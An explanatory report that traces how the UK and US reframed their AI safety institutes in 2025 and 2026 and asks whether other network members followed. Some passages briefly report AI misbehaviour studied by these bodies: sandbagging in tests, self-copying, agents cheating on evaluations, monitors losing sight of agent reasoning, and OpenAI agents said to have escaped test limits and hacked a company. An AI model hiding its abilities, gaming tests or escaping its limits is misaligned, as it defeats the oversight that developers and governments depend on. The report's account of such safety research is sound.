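# Whether other countries followed the UK and US in reframing their AI safety institutes

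## AI safety institutes before 2025, and what counts as following a change

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and studies their risks, usually with no power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of such bodies. Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The UK's science ministry, DSIT (2025), announced the new name "AI Security Institute" on 14 February, and the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The other eight members of the network had bodies based, to varying degrees, on the original UK and US model. It is hard to determine whether those eight followed the change, because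 a government can rename its institute without changing the work, or change the work without renaming it, and may do either for reasons unrelated to the UK or the US.

### What the institutes did

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical bodies inside government with no regulatory powers, and their mandate, the safety of advanced AI, kept them out of most other AI policy. The British institute still has no regulatory powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) noted in November 2026 that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill.

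The institutes' core activity is safety evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. By May 2024 the UK institute had tested whether models could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. It had also tested whether users could bypass the models' safeguards with prompts. Besides testing, the institutes did research, wrote guidance and standards for industry, and exchanged methods with one another, though the amount of work varied greatly between them. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that only the UK had published substantial work on concrete evaluations, while Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development and planned to draw on its partners' tests.

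### From two institutes to ten members

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and took its third name, the AI Safety Institute, around the summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park that November. The US announced its institute at the same time and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. Japan set up its institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. South Korea made its plan for an institute official at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Yoo, Noh and colleagues at the country's Software Policy & Research Institute.

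At Seoul the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, also announced a network of the institutes, TIME reported. Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement and appeared to be members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but in September 2024 the US government named Kenya as the final member instead. The ten members met in San Francisco on 21 November. To mark the network's launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce publicised a joint statement on risk assessment, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content and the findings of a first joint testing exercise.

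Not all ten had an institute. The table shows the status of each in autumn 2024. The names and funding come mostly from a count by Araujo and colleagues, who found seven jurisdictions with a comparable body that October.

| Founding member | Body in autumn 2024 | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25 |
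| Japan | AI Safety Institute | unclear |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, launched in November | C$50 million |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, official plan since May | not in the count |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, designated as the country's safety institute | $37 million at set-up in 2022 |
| European Commission | AI Office, which also regulates | €46.5 million at set-up |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | unclear |
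| Australia | none in the count | – |
| Kenya | none in the count | – |

Five members, or six counting Singapore's designation, had an institute with "safety" in its name or planned one. The rest could not literally copy the British renaming, because they had no institute with that word in its name. Araujo and colleagues also saw a possible "second wave" of institutes that would give more weight to innovation and the benefits of AI alongside safety. They thought France might start it at its own summit in early 2025. The pull away from a pure safety model therefore predates both renamings.

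### What the members had agreed on

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of joint work in its mission statement. Members would research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, work towards common practices for testing it, find shared ways to interpret the tests, and include countries at every level of development. Each area carries the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the whole list applies only "in line with our mandates". Members agreed to compare methods but did not bind themselves to a common standard or a common idea of what an institute is for.

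The members did not define safety either. They wrote of the risks of advanced AI systems in general and listed safety alongside "security, inclusivity, and trust" without distinguishing them. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed a year earlier, was a little more specific. It named the sources of danger as "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", with cybersecurity and biotechnology as the chief concerns and disinformation as a further one. "Safety" therefore included misuse and loss of control from the start, but whether it included social harm was less settled. The broadest reading came in January 2025 from the expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its International AI Safety Report, cited here in the French edition, *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), covers scams, biased outputs, privacy violations and job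 losses as well as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In South Korea, Yoo, Noh and Cho, two of whom worked at the Korean institute, called AI safety a vague concept for policy in *Definition and Scope of AI Safety* and asked whether it was purely technical or also included companies' duties and ethics.

Scholars distinguish safety from security in different ways. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate them by intent, so that safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate attack. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a rule from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, under which safety covers harm a system may do to its surroundings and security covers harm the surroundings may do to the system. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack, that is a security problem under the first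 definition because the harm is deliberate, but a safety problem under the second because the harm flows outward from the system. Much of what the first institutes tested was this kind of misuse, so a government could switch from one word to the other and keep running the same tests.

### How a policy spreads

Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's choice makes the same choice more likely elsewhere. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguished four ways this happens in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the spread of markets and democracy.

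One way a country can follow another is by learning, where officials see evidence that a policy worked abroad and change their minds. Evidence takes time to build up, so a country that renamed its institute within weeks of the UK could hardly have learned from the results. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) add in *Policy Diffusion* that politicians study a policy's effect on voters as closely as its effect on the problem.

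In emulation, a government adopts what respected peers regard as proper, without needing to see results. Gilardi and Wasserfallen concede that researchers find this hard to identify, though timing helps somewhat. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden tracked antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and found that imitation of larger cities wore off sooner than the other ways policies spread. National governments may behave differently from cities, but if the same holds for them, those that simply copied the British label should have done so mostly in 2025.

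Competition leads governments to follow a change when they fear losing ground, above all investment. In the same journal issue, Duane Swank found that after the US reformed its corporate taxes in 1986, economies organised like the American one followed most closely, and the coordinated economies of northern Europe did so less. For AI institutes, the equivalent would be a ministry that worries about looking hostile to AI companies once Washington has put "innovation" in its institute's name.

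Coercion, the fourth route, is pressure from a stronger state that changes a weaker state's incentives. Simmons and colleagues ask for evidence of who applied the pressure, that they wanted this particular policy, and what channel they used. Gilardi and Wasserfallen exclude coercion from diffusion because it does not account for the follower's own motives. It still has to be considered as a possible explanation here because one of the two originators is the United States.

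Diffusion can also take forms other than a new law. Gilardi (2016) points out that governments may copy one another in abandoning a policy, which is one way to describe removing "safety" from an institute's name. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2021), in *Policy Diffusion*, used smoking restrictions in US states to show that earlier adoptions elsewhere can shape how politicians describe an issue before they decide whether to adopt a policy. A reframing can therefore be a case of diffusion even if no policy changes.

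The default assumption is that each government chose independently, which Simmons and colleagues take as their null hypothesis. They also warn of common shocks, events that affect several governments at once. For example, a new model that finds software flaws far better than earlier ones could lead five countries to start cyber testing in the same month without any of them influencing another. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, attributes even the British and American changes to separate causes, although both countries moved away from checking models for catastrophic risk before release.

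### Label, mandate and work

A country can follow a change in its institute's name, its mandate (the tasks that a law, a decree or a minister has given it) or its work (what it does with its staff and money). These can change separately, which organisational sociologists call decoupling. Simmons and colleagues cite a study of governments that ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights. Welfare spending then rose only in the developed countries, while the others had adopted the norm without the practice. An institute could likewise take a new name without changing its work, or change its work under its old name.

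A change at any level counts as following only if evidence links it to the British or American change. It must come after that change and must not have been planned before it. The best further evidence is an official document that cites the British or American decision, or a minister who gives it as a reason. Timing alone is weak evidence, because an event that affected all the countries would produce the same sequence of dates.

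Suppose a small country's AI Safety Institute has forty staff in January 2025. By December its name and founding decree are the same, but twenty of the forty now test whether models can break into computer networks. If the director reassigned them after a visit to London and cited the new AI Security Institute in her budget request, the country followed Britain in its work, though not in name or mandate. If she reassigned them because criminals had shut down the national hospital system, it did not follow Britain. Without a record of her reasons, the cause of the change is unknown. The significance of the change also depends on what the twenty did before. Cyber-attacks were already on the British institute's test list in 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name, so moving staff from biological misuse to cyber misuse would stay within the original model, while moving them from bias or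 loss of control would narrow it.

### "Safety" in other languages

Most of these names also exist in a language other than English, and the English version is sometimes a poor guide to the original. French "sécurité" can mean either safety or security. French also has the word "sûreté", but usage is inconsistent. The French edition of the International AI Safety Report has "sûreté" in its title and "sécurité" in the header of its opening page. In French, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada uses "sécurité" for both the Canadian institute and the international network. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), published on 12 November 2024, quotes the responsible minister praising a "Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". A press release from CIFAR, the research organisation that published Brooks's article, has the same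 sentence with "Safety Institute" in it. Someone probably translated the French name back into English. A reader who found only Brooks's version might conclude that Canada had moved to "security" three months before Britain.

A count based on English names would list France with the UK as a country that changed to "security", but France chose its institute's name first. The institute opened on 31 January 2025, two weeks before the British announcement. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) gives its full name as "Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle". LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory and one of the institute's four member bodies, translates this as "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security". "Sécurité" can also mean "safety", but the translation is not plainly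 wrong, since LNE gives national security in AI as one of the institute's purposes. France may well have meant both senses.

Korean has separate words for safety ("anjeon") and security in the sense of protection against intruders ("boan"), and the Korean institute's name uses "anjeon". The official English version of the country's AI law, from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), has an article headed "AI Safety Institute", and CSET's English version, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), also uses "safety". Japan's institute spells out the English words in Japanese script, roughly "sēfuti insutityūto", so its name borrows the 2023 label directly. In both countries a switch to "security" would be as visible as it was in Britain. An unchanged name shows that the government kept the word "safety", but not what the institute's staff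 are doing. For example, the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* page lists "National security risk response" among its core responsibilities.

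## The United Kingdom: from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then the UK's secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government issued a press release that day, and on 24 February Kyle sent a letter to a parliamentary committee and made a written statement to Parliament. The three documents describe the change in different words, which make it seem larger in some than in others.

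### The Munich announcement

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) tied the name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Weapons and cyber-attacks were already on the institute's test list, so crime was the main addition, and Kyle created a criminal misuse team for it. The team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on issues such as stopping abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

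The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. At least some of these ties already existed. Kyle (2025) described the work with the defence laboratory in his letter as under way, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke in the press release of a "deepening partnership with the national security community".

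The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, objected to this part of the announcement. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She argued that using the models this way would itself endanger national security, because they have exploitable weaknesses and may leak sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that superficial checks would approve systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services. A unit separate from the institute negotiated the agreement, but the institute tests Anthropic's models.

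Kyle cited both risk and economic growth as reasons for the new name. He told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over 18 months. He also thought the new name was closer to what the public expected of such a body. The government added in the press release that a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI, so that more people would use it and the economy would grow. Kyle did not cite US government policy as a reason in any of the three documents.

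In the letter, Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which covers both models that anyone can download and models that a company keeps on its own servers.

### What fell outside the remit

The government wrote in its press release that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle repeated this almost word for word in his letter. His written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), was milder. It said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on judging what is biased, and that the new name suited "the priorities they have always focussed on". The press release set a limit on future work, which the statement presented as existing practice.

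The institute had done some work on bias. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a Fortune article, reported that the institute had addressed how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had given it these tasks, and it had invited grant applications on them. Meyer mentions no work on free speech as such, so excluding that topic may not have changed the institute's work.

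Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the change could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He could not tell whether the government had another plan for them. Ten days later, Kyle wrote in his letter that his department would handle bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He did not say that either programme would test the most advanced models, as the institute does, so his letter only partly addresses Birtwistle's concern.

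Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at the potential for AI "running amok". The press release partly supports this, because every risk it names involves a person misusing AI. But in both his letter and his written statement, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may also come "from the models themselves", and wrote that the government could not afford to ignore these risks. He may have added the passage in response to criticism, or the press office may have just left the subject out of the first day's press release.

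Accounts of the overall change also conflict. Kyle said in the press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", then promised a "renewed focus" in the same sentence. Hogarth said that the focus had been on security from the start. In December 2025 the institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, describes a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The entry misdates the renaming to January 2025, so it is weaker evidence than the British documents.

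### The Paris summit in the same week

The AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, had ended three days before Kyle spoke in Munich. Neither the UK nor the US signed its declaration. The British government cited concerns about "global governance" and national security, Meyer reported, while many observers attributed the American refusal to the declaration's references to inclusive AI. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not "to talk about AI safety". Meyer concluded that the renaming appeared to be part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump.

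The timing fits that reading but is weak evidence for it. The US did not rename its own institute until June, so Britain had no American name to copy. The government must also have begun to arrange the criminal misuse team and the Anthropic agreement before Vance's speech. The exclusion of bias is stronger evidence for Meyer's reading. The Trump administration was hostile to diversity and inclusion programmes, and the institute could have studied biological weapons and cyber-attacks without a minister announcing that it would not study bias. The three documents do not show whether Kyle wanted to reassure Washington or to keep a technical body out of a domestic argument about censorship.

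The timing mattered to officials in other countries, whatever the reason for it. Within one week, Britain refused to sign a declaration that the US had also refused to sign, and then dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

### Money and staff after the renaming

The budget shows no change of direction. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) published plans to give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which it said was "to maintain current operations". The annual budget therefore falls by about 9 per cent after the first year, before inflation. The five-year total is £306 million, roughly three times the £100 million until 2030 that Araujo and colleagues counted in 2024, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

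By July 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the ministry's annual report (DSIT, 2026). In the report, the ministry still described the institute's subject as "AI safety and security research". Beaumont had previously been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Yoshua Bengio was one of the institute's advisers.

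The new name and remit also outlasted the politicians who introduced them. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and by September the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, held a post split between the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. The older word, "safety", remained in use in Parliament. Onwurah wrote to Narayan that month about a group of OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits and hacked another company. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked about the UK's "AI safety framework".

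### What the institute studied

The institute's research is the best test of Kyle's claim that its work would not change. In March 2025, a few weeks after Munich, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* covered technical work on people misusing AI to cause large-scale harm and on developers losing control of highly intelligent systems. Two months later the institute published a research agenda whose priorities included cyber-attacks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse. The agenda also covered autonomous systems that escape human control, the effects of widespread AI on the economy and society, and the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary, *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*.

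The agenda therefore kept a good deal of social research, contrary to Meyer's expectations. Beaumont's review of 2025 included a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, which the institute published in *Science*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) had chapters on societal impacts and loss of control, and its cover included the words "safety", "security" and "opportunity". In spring 2026 the institute published work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, alongside its cyber tests of new OpenAI models. The institute does not list bias among the research areas on its website. The exclusion seems to have applied to bias in particular and not to social harms in general.

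The institute also continued to fund research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. By February 2026, its Alignment Project had £27 million from the institute and outside partners, and the institute had announced the first 60 funded projects. In 2025, its researchers built a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself and tested ways of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do during a test. Neither line of research fits a narrow definition of security as protection against deliberate human attack.

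In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on a related problem, the difficulty of monitoring AI agents. AI companies increasingly use models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and often use a second model to monitor them. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. This works only if signs of bad behaviour show up in what the monitor reads. In tests of unreleased models, the team found that many of the properties that make such oversight possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it published a warning on the subject in May. The paper's abstract includes the sentence "Alignment is not solved". The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls monitorability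 a priority research area.

A few days earlier, the institute's new directors had raised the same concern with the prime minister in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027.

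By then the British government was treating loss of control as a security matter. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) listed loss of control among the risks that ministers might address by strengthening a cyber security bill. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents caused by AI agents. The government had come to use "security" to include much of what "safety" had meant at Bletchley.

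Some of the AI Security Institute's work did follow Kyle's instructions by testing Chinese models. The institute compared the cyber abilities of open and closed models and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

There is less public evidence of the criminal misuse team's work. Beaumont did not name the team among the year's ten achievements, and the institute's website does not include criminal misuse in its seven example research areas. The team may have been small, or its results may have been too sensitive to publish. The institute warned in its 2025 agenda that it could not disclose the full scope of its methods and aims. DSIT's plans give the institute's budget as a single line, so outsiders cannot work out how much went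 to cyber testing, crime or alignment.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a larger disruption in September 2026, when the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. They say its remit is that of a security research body, and argue that ministers would have to widen it deliberately for the institute to help build up a British industry of private AI testers.

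### What another country could have copied

The institute's research changed less than the announcement suggested. Kyle was mostly right that the work would continue, but he added crime to the institute's remit and removed bias from it. The table separates the parts of the change that another government could have adopted.

| Level | What Britain did in 2025 | What a copy would look like |
|---|---|---|
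| Name | Replaced "safety" with "security" | The same replacement after February 2025 |
| Mandate | Excluded bias and free speech | A minister or decree setting the same limit |
| Mandate | Added crime, through a team shared with the Home Office | A joint team with an interior ministry or the police |
| Mandate | Ordered tests of models from any country, open or closed | A similar order, or a programme to test foreign open models |
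| Work | Continued research on misuse, alignment and loss of control | Little that differs from an ordinary safety institute |

Britain does not seem to have required its partners to adopt the new name. The AI Security Institute announced that Britain signed an agreement in May 2026 with the Australian AI Safety Institute to share research and testing methods.

Excluding bias would be the riskiest part of the UK's change for other countries to copy. Kyle could cite other programmes in his department that dealt with discrimination, but a government whose AI institute was the only public body working on bias would lose that work.

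## The United States: from safety to standards, then to Super Intelligence

The Trump administration planned to keep "safety" in the US AI Safety Institute's name and add "leadership", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published on 29 May. An early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. Five days after the article appeared, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would instead become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

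The reason the planned name changed is unclear. Lutnick was still talking about safety on 27 May, when he told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" He added that the government would not regulate models, as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported.

### The tasks in Lutnick's statement

Lutnick made the change at President Trump's direction. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He did not say what censorship he meant. The institute had no power to regulate, so by "regulations" he can hardly have meant its own rules. The new centre stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology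 (NIST).

Lutnick defined the centre first by the companies it would serve, as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Cooperation remained voluntary, as under President Biden, and the centre was to sign agreements with AI developers and evaluators. It would also write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. This was ordinary work for a body inside NIST, but Lutnick now put the word "standards" in the centre's name.

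The centre would also continue to test for dangerous capabilities, leading unclassified evaluations of those that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three were on the British institute's test list in 2024. Lutnick's list is not exhaustive, but the word "demonstrable" favours risks that testers can already show. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in advance, and he did not mention it. He also left out synthetic content, although his department had publicised funding for research on it when the international network launched seven months earlier.

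Two of the six tasks concern foreign competitors. The centre would compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, and track the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would also look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, hidden functions that let someone access or control a system. It would coordinate this work and its other evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. Lutnick also expected it to work with the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

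The centre's remaining task, the one that matters most to other countries, was to represent US interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The network's members had agreed in 2024 to work towards common testing practices. One member, the European Commission's AI Office, was itself a regulator, and another, South Korea, was preparing to apply an AI law. Lutnick had therefore given the centre a political task that could set it against these technical partners.

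### How the American change differs from the British one

The two governments kept much the same tests for weapons and cyber-attacks and changed different things around them.

| Subject | United Kingdom, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Word that replaced "safety" | "Security" | "Standards and innovation" |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept | Kept |
| Criminal misuse | Added, with a dedicated team | Not listed |
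| Risks from the models themselves | Acknowledged by the minister | Not listed |
| Bias and free speech | Excluded by name | Not named, though Lutnick attacked "censorship" |
| Foreign models | Test models from any country | Look for flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models |
| Regulation by other countries | No instruction | Oppose it where "burdensome and unnecessary" |

The British name still refers to a danger, "security", unlike the American "standards and innovation". But security is also prominent in the American centre's task list, so a reader who knew only the names would overestimate the difference in what the two bodies test. The larger difference is that the American centre has duties towards industry and foreign regulation that the British institute does not.

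Lutnick did not mention Britain in his statement, just as Kyle had not mentioned American policy in February, so neither government publicly presented its change as following the other's. This makes it harder to identify a follower among the other eight members. A country that chose "security" would resemble Britain, while one that put innovation or standards first would resemble the US. But a country could also have reached the US position independently, since Araujo and colleagues had noticed institutes moving towards innovation in 2024.

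### A change of priorities or a change of name

Carvao (2025), in an opinion article listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the new name as "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He wrote that the US had moved from emphasising long-term risk and public accountability in AI governance to putting innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, took the opposite view. Its president, Brad Carson, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying that the focus on security flaws, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models showed that the administration understood that innovation and security "must go hand in hand". The organisation also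 pointed out that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI had begun in Trump's first term. Carson wanted Congress to give the centre more resources and authority, which would have been harder to ask for if he had said it had abandoned its purpose.

Carson makes a good case about testing, because the centre kept the core evaluations of 2024. The draft that Axios described also supports his case. Carvao has the better case on the centre's purpose, because continuity in testing doesn't explain why a body that measures AI models should resist foreign regulation or seek dominance in standards. But his contrast makes the old institute sound grander than it was, since it had a small budget and no regulatory powers.

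### The technology agreements of 2025

A few months later the US made technology agreements with three other members of the network: the UK on 18 September 2025, Japan on 28 October and South Korea on 29 October. Each is a non-binding memorandum known as a Technology Prosperity Deal and covers AI as well as other fields, such as quantum computing.

All three agreements name the partner's institute. The governments said the US centre would work with the UK's AI Security Institute, Japan's AI Safety Institute and South Korea's AI Safety Institute to develop methods of measuring AI models, work on standards, and better understand what the most advanced models can do. They described the shared aim as secure AI innovation. The British agreement also provides for the two institutes to exchange staff.

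These agreements gave Washington a way to influence its partners. The joint tasks closely match the centre's mandate, and "measurement" was one of the words that replaced "safety" in the international network's name that December. But Simmons and colleagues' test for coercion also requires evidence that the stronger state wanted the particular policy, and the agreements suggest that Washington was not seeking new names. American officials signed two documents that called the partner an AI Safety Institute, nearly five months after dropping the phrase at home. If they had wanted Tokyo and Seoul to rename their institutes, this would have been a convenient time to ask. Influence on the institutes' work is more plausible, because an institute with few staff that takes on joint projects in measurement and standards has fewer people left for anything else.

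### Evaluations and standards

The centre's published evaluations of named models in 2026 follow the part of its mandate on adversaries. In April it evaluated V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NIST. It then assessed GLM-5.2, an open model that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released on 16 June. NIST also published an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

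The British institute had also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, so a body named for security and one named for standards examined the same Chinese models. They may have chosen them independently, since the models' release gave both a reason to test them. The institutes also continued to work together, and NIST lists a joint project in its 2026 news.

Other projects match the new name more closely. The centre signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. Under a separate agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, it supports evaluations of AI models that agencies may obtain through a federal service called USAi. NIST published reports on the statistics of evaluating language models and on monitoring AI systems after release. It also started an initiative to make AI agents, which act on their users' behalf, secure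 and interoperable so that businesses and the public would adopt them with confidence.

The centre's work still returns to older safety questions. NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features a research post about cheating in evaluations of AI agents. If a model can pass a test by cheating, the result is a poor guide to what the model can do, whether the tester is concerned with safety, security or commercial quality. In autumn 2026 the centre also issued practices for dealing with incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. Such incidents happen before any customer receives the model, so they can include the model's own behaviour as well as outside attacks. Lutnick had not listed loss of control among the centre's subjects, but it is difficult to prepare for such incidents without considering it.

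The centre also drafted a guide to evaluating "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. For example, testers use the idea to judge whether a chatbot makes it easier for a beginner to produce a dangerous pathogen.

### Model testing under the June 2026 order

In June 2026 Trump gave the government a larger role in testing models before release, but assigned the main decisions to the security agencies. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he praised his administration for removing "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers and wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations".

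The framework is voluntary for companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury develop a secret benchmark for cyber capabilities, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. The NSA uses the benchmark to evaluate new models, and the agency's director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure. Companies can also ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify as covered.

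In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The government also did not publish any criteria for choosing trusted partners. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards and that NIST publish criteria for the partners. She accepts that outside assessors would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts.

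Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the centre as having a role in the framework's testing of frontier systems before deployment, but does not specify the role. The centre's 2025 mandate allowed it to lead only unclassified evaluations, which limits what it could do with a secret benchmark.

Britain put "security" in its institute's name and continued to run cyber tests there, while the US left the word out and then gave the decisive cyber assessment to an intelligence agency. Most of the US turn to security therefore happened outside the American institute. American reviews also caused the British institute to temporarily lose access to new models in September.

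### Leadership and independence

The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, the Associated Press reported on 8 November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST had since also served as the centre's acting director. The centre received $10 million a year, the same as in 2024/25 and about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Lutnick had expanded its duties without any visible increase in funding.

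Control also moved towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters took both details from the news website The Information, whose sources were officials at the Commerce Department and the White House. The White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

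Two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. All the sources were anonymous, but former staff and a serving White House official would have different reasons to talk, and their accounts agree on the direction of the move.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The critics' worry has some basis, because the centre's mandate already makes it the industry's main government contact, and companies can refuse to take part. But the centre was never independent of the executive branch. It belonged to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss, so the move made existing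 political control more direct. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) published the text of a bill about a Commerce Department centre, apparently this one. The bill would allow the secretary to study whether the centre should become an agency of the department and whether it needed more authority.

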